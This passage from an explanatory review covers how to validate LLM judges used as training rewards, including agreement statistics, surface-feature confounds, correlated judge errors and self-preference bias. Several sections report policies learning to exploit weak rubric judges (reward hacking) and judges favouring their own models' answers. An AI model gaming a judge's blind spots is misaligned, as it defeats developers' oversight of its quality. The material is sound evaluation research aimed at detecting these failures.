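Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. Adding four scored examples to the prompt brought this to nine. No model passed on the remaining dataset, MT-Bench, whose task is closest to grading a chatbot's answers. Results also varied within datasets. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

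A later study, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), had 288 people rate ten pairs each, too few per person to compare the judge with any individual. It instead reported the judge's average share from step 2, which is informative but doesn't give a yes-or-no result.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used the test on 103 criteria for grading 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. Models passed on 90 of the criteria. But the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so the best results may be partly due to luck. A developer who tries this many configurations should test the best one again on new answers.

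*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), written by a team that included all three of the test's creators, adapts the test to cases where different people rate different answers. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of answers with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than a tenth in at least about 95% of the samples. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, it can fall to no lower than 0.56.

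Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%). The test often needed only about 100 answers. Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset with known correct labels. There, eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Even random verdicts can pass when people barely agree with one another, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

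### Choices that change the result

Agreement on total scores can be higher than agreement on individual criteria, because wrongly passing one criterion can cancel out wrongly failing another. Training usually uses the total, but agreement on each criterion shows which criteria need rewording. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis, reports that three judges had kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 overall and 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

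Pooling the marks from different criteria can also inflate kappa. Suppose people pass 90% of answers on one criterion and 10% on another, and the judge passes answers at random at the same rates. Agreement on each criterion is 82% and kappa is zero. Pooling the marks leaves agreement at 82% but lowers chance agreement to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.64, only because the judge matches people's pass rate on each criterion. Averaging the separate kappas avoids this. In Huang and colleagues' second study, pooling and averaging both give the judge a kappa of 0.65.

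Comparing a judge with the raters' majority vote gives the judge an unfair advantage over raters who are compared with one another. If three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, two raters agree on 68% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while the judge agrees with the majority on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one rater. A fairer method is to compare the judge with each rater separately, as Han and colleagues do, or to leave one rater out.

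Some answers have no single correct verdict. If a criterion requires a "brief" explanation, a rater may find either verdict on a 150-word answer reasonable but still have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that forcing such choices and then combining them into one "gold" label can mislead people validating a judge. Developers can instead let raters mark every verdict they would accept, and separately report the answers for which raters accept more than one.

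Sample size matters most for the rarer verdict. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 76% to 90%. Kappa is even less certain because it depends heavily on the ten answers the person failed. If the judge had failed four of them instead of two, kappa would have been 0.29 instead of 0.11. Adding more failing answers gives a better estimate of the false-positive rate, but it also changes kappa, so the report should state how the answers were chosen.

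Finally, errors tend to cluster. If a judge misunderstands a question, it may get several criteria wrong on every answer to it. Suppose a developer collects eight marks on each of 50 prompts, and marks on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 marks carry about as much information as 129 independent ones. Huang and colleagues' first study has a similar limitation, because its 180 comparisons between the judge and a person come from only 90 replies. To get a margin of error that accounts for this clustering, developers can repeatedly draw random samples of whole prompts, with all their marks, and see how much the result varies.

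## What high agreement does and does not show

A judge that agrees with human raters about as often as they agree with one another can stand in for a similar rater on answers like the ones sampled. This is enough for many evaluations. But agreement doesn't show why the judge reached its verdicts, or how it would grade other kinds of answers.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour that policies pick up in training, used its judge to track changes in harm during training, not to measure how harmful the answers were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 between an annotator's harm ratings and those of the other two annotators, and 0.79 between the judge's ratings and the annotators'. The judge ranked answers about as consistently as an annotator did, but it tended to rate them as less harmful. The researchers tracked changes because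 a constant offset cancels out when ratings are compared over time.

An overall agreement figure also mixes easy answers with hard ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated notes describing changes to code, and on nearly half of the notes their ratings spanned at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. Much of GPT-4's apparent advantage over people on these contested notes can come from how researchers pick the items. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them lowers those raters' measured agreement but doesn't affect the score of anyone whose ratings weren't used in the choice. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place in a similar test on code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the other raters. Across all items, the best judge from each original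 study scored below a fairly matched human baseline.

### A stable judge can miss real changes

Most tests of judges check whether irrelevant changes, such as a different order or format, alter the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add a second condition: the verdict should change when an edit alters the quality that the judge is supposed to measure. This gives two numbers:

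stability = irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged / all irrelevant edits

sensitivity = relevant edits that change the verdict / all relevant edits

A judge that passes everything has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has the opposite scores. Both judges are useless despite a perfect score on one measure, and averaging the two measures gives each judge a middling 0.5. The judge that passes everything will also have high percentage agreement with human raters if they pass most of the answers.

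Chen and colleagues tested whether judges detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model edited sentences that matched their evidence, and a model from another family checked that the facts and style hadn't changed. Three people then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and decided whether one of them claimed too much. People made this decision because a model might have missed the same overclaims as the judges. The final test used 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones.

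Seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, graded the sentences in four domains. Chen and colleagues turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept the judge's stability at 0.90 or higher. Stability averaged 0.945 but sensitivity only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most of these changes (56%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (9%).

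The table shows how often the verdict changed after some of the edits. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some patients" becomes "all patients" | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | "when taken daily" disappears | 37.9% |
| Widen the population | "older patients" becomes "patients" | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | "reduces" becomes "substantially reduces" | 23.5% |
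| Remove a hedge | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses (irrelevant) | "Taken daily, it helps" becomes "It helps, taken daily" | 8.4% |
| Change the formatting (irrelevant) | A word becomes bold | 2.9% |

The judges were better at detecting an increase in a claim's scope than an increase in its certainty. A policy trained with such a judge would lose little reward by leaving out "may".

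The result covers only one quality, overclaiming in scientific sentences, and the edits were often a word or two long. A judge might do better with a specific criterion, such as "says that the benefit is uncertain". It might also lower its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off, which the experiment would count as a miss. The stability figure of 0.945 doesn't cover added length, one of the best-known ways to sway a judge. Chen and colleagues dropped edits that padded or elaborated a sentence because the annotators couldn't agree on whether those edits left its claim unchanged.

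Small differences still matter in training, because the answers being compared may be nearly alike. Developers can run the same kind of test on their own judge. For the bicarbonate question, they could change the dose in a good answer from 150 to 780 and check that the judge fails it. They could then reformat the original answer and check that it still passes.

### Agreement that comes from surface features

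A judge and a person may agree because both prefer longer or neater answers. To see how far this could go, Chen and colleagues took five public datasets that researchers use to validate judges and reward models, and tried to predict the labels without assessing the content. Their simple predictors used only length, counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, or short sequences of characters. Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

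| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, and the predictors did only slightly better than chance on it.

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's votes therefore does no better than a program that can't tell whether an answer is true. Controlling for length is also hard. RewardBench is designed to stop longer answers from winning, but picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench controls for style best because it pairs answers in several styles, so style reveals little about which answer is right.

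This problem is in the labels, so auditing the judge won't reveal it. Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers in any of their 21 judges, but agreement with MT-Bench's voters is still weak evidence if length and formatting can predict so many of the votes.

One good reply is that the predictors learned from part of each dataset before predicting the rest, which a judge working from a prompt alone normally doesn't do. The patterns they learned were also largely specific to one dataset. Chen and colleagues could test predictors across datasets in only two cases, and kappa was 0.16 and 0.11, compared with 0.35 for predictions within MT-Bench. Another good reply is that surface features can reflect real quality, since a more complete answer is often longer. The data can't show whether MT-Bench's voters liked length itself or the qualities that came with it.

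Training can break that link, because a policy can make an answer longer without making it more complete. The best test is therefore a set of pairs in which the worse answer looks better, as in much of RubricBench. For ordinary test sets, developers can report the judge's agreement alongside that of the best predictor that uses only surface features. The difference shows how much the judge adds.

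### When judges agree with one another

Human ratings are expensive, so developers sometimes compare several AI judges and take agreement among them as a good sign. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 analysed each case. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how comprehensively each analysis covered four steps of legal reasoning, with the court's own assessment as a reference.

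The judges agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, while the students' alpha was only 0.09. Each judge's rank correlation with the students' average score was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share rather than with human judgment.

Human agreement this low doesn't support such a firm conclusion. Alpha was low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, and students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Even so, three raters who differ this much on the exact score produce an unreliable average. If 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's scores, the reliability of the average is:

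(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that knew the analyses' quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with the students' average. This estimate is rough because alpha also counts differences in strictness that matter less for a correlation. But GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks much better when compared with a maximum of about 0.48. The study shows that judges can agree with one another without closely matching the available human raters. It can't show whether the judges or the students were closer to the truth.

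The overall comparisons were more reliable than the individual scores. GPT-5.4 wrote its analyses with three prompts, and every student and every judge ranked the prompts in the same order. These judges may therefore be good enough to choose between prompts, but training requires reliable scores for individual answers.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine people who rated 300 answers written by GPT-2, a very weak model. The judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human rating. Noisy human ratings can't explain this, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. When the judges scored each answer three times, they gave exactly the same score on 97% and 92% of the answers. Both judges are small and dated, so the result reveals little about current ones, but it does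 show that repeating a judgment can't replace checking it against people.

Agreement among models is still useful for deciding which tasks to give them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Ahmed and colleagues of ten annotation tasks, in which models agreed with people more on the tasks where the models also agreed with one another. Low agreement among models is therefore a good reason to bring in human raters. High agreement is encouraging, but Baltes and colleagues point out that comparing several sources doesn't prove that any one judge is valid.

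### Shared errors across model families

Several judges provide a strong check only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

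Some overlap is unsurprising, because a tempting wrong answer can fool anyone. But it still weakens a panel of judges, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured by how much. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives:

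effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli predicted for independent judges. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

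Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge from each of the seven families had only 1.9 effective votes. At the same average correlation, a reference panel of three judges would have 1.7 effective votes, and a panel of any size would have at most 2.6. By a similar measure, human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, though that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

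Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the same nine judges had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The panel's majority was right on 91% of the unanimous items and 63% of the rest, so disagreement within a panel can still help find verdicts that a person should check.

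Rubric grading shows the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. On all seven datasets with ordered scores, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels.

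Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, was most confident about. The ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Using more expensive judges made little difference.

The human labels may explain some of the errors, since the raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention. On the datasets with several raters per answer, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Whatever the cause, adding another judge would rarely have revealed that the first one differed from the human label.

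### Answers change during training

All of these tests use answers that already exist, while training produces new ones and favours those that score highly.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges on school-level mathematics problems with known answers. One judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, initially passed 27% of incorrect answers at a cut-off that passed 80% of correct ones. After a small policy was trained against it for 100 to 150 steps, it passed 86% of incorrect answers. If a quarter of the policy's answers were correct and the judge kept passing 80% of those, its verdicts would be right 75% of the time before training and about 30% afterwards, even though the judge hadn't changed.

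A judge's performance can also shift without any training. *PromptOps* (2026) compared judge set-ups while the mix of answers changed. With a GPT judge, the two most accurate set-ups before the change had a typical error of 0.37 points against the reference scores. Immediately after the change, a different set-up was the most accurate, with an error of 0.49 points.

Agreement measured before training still helps in choosing a judge. Across 12 policy-judge pairings, Wang found that judges that better separated right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to pass fewer wrong ones by the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the same small policy, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%. The stronger judge was clearly the better choice, but its starting error rate did not predict its later one well.

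Developers therefore need to measure agreement again on the trained policy's answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, compares its training judge with a judge from another model family on 2,000 conversations from the final policy. The two judges agreed closely on safety (kappa 0.87). This makes errors that only the training judge makes less likely, but it doesn't rule out errors that both judges share.

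Checking against people can also catch those. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that predicts how people will respond to an explanation when deciding whether something was made by a person or an AI. The model learned from people's responses to explanations written before the policy was trained. The researchers then froze it and compared its predictions with people's decisions in 11,774 new trials, using explanations from four trained policies.

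## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

Some grading errors depend on which model wrote the answer. If a judge passes its own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, testing it only on other models' answers won't reveal this bias. The bias matters most when developers train a model on grades from itself or a closely related model.

Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers is not enough to show bias, because those answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study led from Stanford University, found that Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above competing ones 99.4% of the time. But the study's eight judges together put Opus's answer first in 69% of rankings, so most of that win rate was deserved.

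A judge can favour its own family's answers even when it gives them only about half the points. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the other three gave them 54.4%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, and the Qwen judge's figure was higher because Qwen's answers were better. The other two families' judges favoured their own by 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

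A fair test has to hold answer quality constant. Researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with known results, give the same answer to several judges, or replace the judge's own answer with an equally good or bad one from another model.

### Mistakes that a program can confirm

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. Twelve models solved 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and each of the 5,685 tests for those problems became a yes-or-no criterion. The same models then judged whether each solution would pass each test, and running the code gave the correct verdict. The measure of self-preference was:

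ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows some of the results, along with ratios for HealthBench.

| Judge | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
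| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

A judge can have a large ratio and still make few errors. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. If its own code fails only 6% of the tests, it gives six wrong passes per 1,000 marks on that code.

GPT-5 marked 128 of its own 337 failures as passes (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Its accuracy could still be 97% because those 128 errors were only about 2% of all the marks it gave its own code.

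GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, because a model that programs well makes subtler mistakes. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own failed programs about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. This difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the ratio. However, these comparisons used only 209 and 247 tests, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

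The effect was much smaller on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 came from just seven wrong passes.

On HealthBench, five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, so they were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. Self-preference still changed some overall scores substantially. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high. The other ten judges' errors in scoring themselves ranged from −2.1 to +2.6 points.

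HealthBench has no program that gives correct verdicts, so the reference was a majority vote of judges from five model families. The ratios therefore measure how far a judge differs from other models, not from physicians. They may also be too low, because the vote included a judge from each model's own family. Leaving out OpenAI's judge raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

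On IFEval, the nine open models showed considerably more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when grading by rubric, perhaps because a judge can recognise its own answer more easily next to another model's. Giving one overall grade produced about as much self-preference as using a rubric.

### The same answer with different judges

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on 620 clinical questions that American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then scored all eight answers on five criteria and ranked them, without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

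rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is +2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table includes two other measures for comparison.

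| Judge | Rank bias | Own score minus outside judges' score (0 to 5 scale) | Win rate of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge is strict with every answer but less strict with its own. In GRPO training, the ranking matters more than the raw score.

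The rubric made little difference to the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Part of the 1.22-place gap is a side effect of ranking. When an outside judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down on average. If all eight judges favoured themselves equally, this effect would account for an eighth of the gap.

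A more serious limitation is that physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. A judge might rank its own answer higher because it correctly gives credit for a point that the outside judges missed. The study shows that the choice of judge changes the ranking, but not yet which ranking is right.

### Hidden names and "your own" labels

Ansari and colleagues also repeated 200 of the questions with the name of the model shown on each answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

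Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to have found the opposite. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 instead of writing anything. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. When the sets had no labels saying whose they were, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. But this preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly every set similar scores.

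The preference returned when the prompt labelled the source of each set. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model". The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

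The two studies are compatible if the text and the label affect judges separately. The medical judges read full answers, where wording, reasoning and choice of facts could each lead a model to favour its own answer. The story sets contained no original wording, which may be why the judges showed no preference without labels.

The labels also differed. "Your own" directly identifies the selection as the judge's, whereas a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows the name is its own. The judge may also associate the name with the model's reputation. The medical judges already strongly favoured their own answers, which left less room for a label to increase that preference. This explanation is untested because neither study labelled the medical answers "your own".

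### How much is ordinary error?

Sceptics argue that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. Where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the other answer in the pair.

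On a mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers over correct ones 33% of the time and other models' wrong answers 38% of the time, so it judged poorly but did not favour its own answers. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answers 44% of the time and other models' worse answers 21% of the time, a gap that is hard to explain as ordinary error.

Overall, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the original results, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% is misleadingly small. By the same calculation, ordinary error explains 47% of Gemma's result, even though Gemma was twice as likely to choose a worse answer when that answer was its own. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier, and in several families the larger models kept more of their self-preference.

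Ordinary leniency can't explain the LiveCodeBench ratios, because they compare a judge's errors on its own code with its errors on other models' code. But the sceptics are right that many published figures are too high. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that much of the self-preference on tasks with known answers was deserved. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had got wrong.

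Some judges are biased against themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored nearly equally, using similar pairs without the model's own answer as a baseline. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. However, if the two scoring judges overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself even if it judged them accurately.

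*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

Self-preference is common, but its size and even its direction depend on the judge and the task, so developers need to test their own judge on their own task. One way is to collect answers that fail the same held-out check, some from the policy and some from unrelated models, and compare how often the judge passes each group. Developers should report the counts as well as the ratio of the two pass rates, because a ratio based on seven errors means little.

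### Possible causes

One explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked five models questions about long texts and had them judge one another's answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it (0.63). Similarly, in Pombal and colleagues' study, open models had a ratio of 1.88 on code they identified as their own and 0.72 on the rest of their code.

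The causation behind these correlations could also run the other way, since a judge might identify the answer it prefers as its own. Mahbub and Feng therefore replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Recognition and harmful self-preference both fell, and the same edits had much less effect when the judge graded other models' answers. This is better evidence that recognition, or something about the wording, contributes to the bias.

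A judge may also favour an answer because it finds the wording predictable, even if it doesn't recognise the answer. Awuni and colleagues measured how likely each judge was to write the answers it graded. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, because predictable answers may also be better in ways that raise the judge's scores. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on code persisted even among the most predictable answers, with a ratio of 1.48.

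The evidence on length is mixed. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, but outside judges were given the same answers, so a preference for long answers that all judges share can't produce rank bias. Self-preference was weaker on a model's longer answers to single questions and stronger on its longer consultations. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest, possibly because long code is harder to check.

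A judge may also favour its own answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further. With the differences in style gone, the judge apparently favoured its own answer because of the content, and rewording can't remove that bias.

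### What reduces self-preference

The best-supported remedy is a panel of judges from different families. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no reduction was clearly larger than chance would produce. Some bias remains because judges from different families make many of the same errors, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors during training.

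In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, replacing a balanced panel with one in which one judge shared a model family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes. Some of those changes may be noise, because the judges often reversed their verdicts when the order of the answers was switched.

Developers can also avoid using any model from the policy's family as a judge. Switching to another model in the same family isn't enough, because GPT-5 passed GPT-OSS-120B's failures about 12 times as often as it passed failures by unrelated models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that some bias may remain because different families are trained on overlapping data.

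Disguising who wrote an answer has limited value. Changing a few words helps, and Mahbub and Feng got similar results by restyling code without changing what it does. The paraphrasing experiment shows that a more thorough disguise can backfire. Hiding model names is easy but did not reduce the bias in the medical study, though prompts should still never tell a judge that an answer is its own.

Dropping criteria on which judges often disagree also reduced self-preference on IFEval. But these may be the criteria that most need human judgement. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on topics such as emergency referrals, which a medical rubric can hardly leave out. Rewording such criteria or having people grade them is safer than dropping them.

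Changes to the judge's instructions have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict is less reliable. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduces the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes increased self-preference, especially in Qwen models. In Pombal and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, more reasoning did not clearly reduce self-preference.

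## Using a generated rubric as the training reward

Training rewards a policy for finding flaws in its rubric and judge that earlier checks missed. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured this effect in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated from reference answers.

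In each domain, the team trained one policy with a weak judge and one with a strong judge. A reference panel of three stronger models graded answers saved during training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of marks in both domains.

### When the judge is wrong

A rising score can reflect better answers, more mistakes by the judge, or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to pass:

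exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the judge passes it now but failed it at the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1. The exploitation rate is the rejected share of the newly credited weight, which here is 4/10, or 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

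| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The exploitation rate in medicine rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

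The rate could rise even if the policy doesn't learn to exploit the judge, because the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits when real improvement slows. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and was still at 31.6% at the end.

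Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs and had GPT-5.4 explain what the judge had failed to enforce in each case. The explanations fall into three types that are about equally common. The examples here are invented and use the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36% | Recommends about 150 mEq and explains why the full 780 is unsafe | Gives the dose without the explanation |
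| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Warns that correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous | Says to give the drug slowly |
| Matching the topic and not the exact claim | 29% | Recommends repeat blood tests | Says to monitor the patient closely |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

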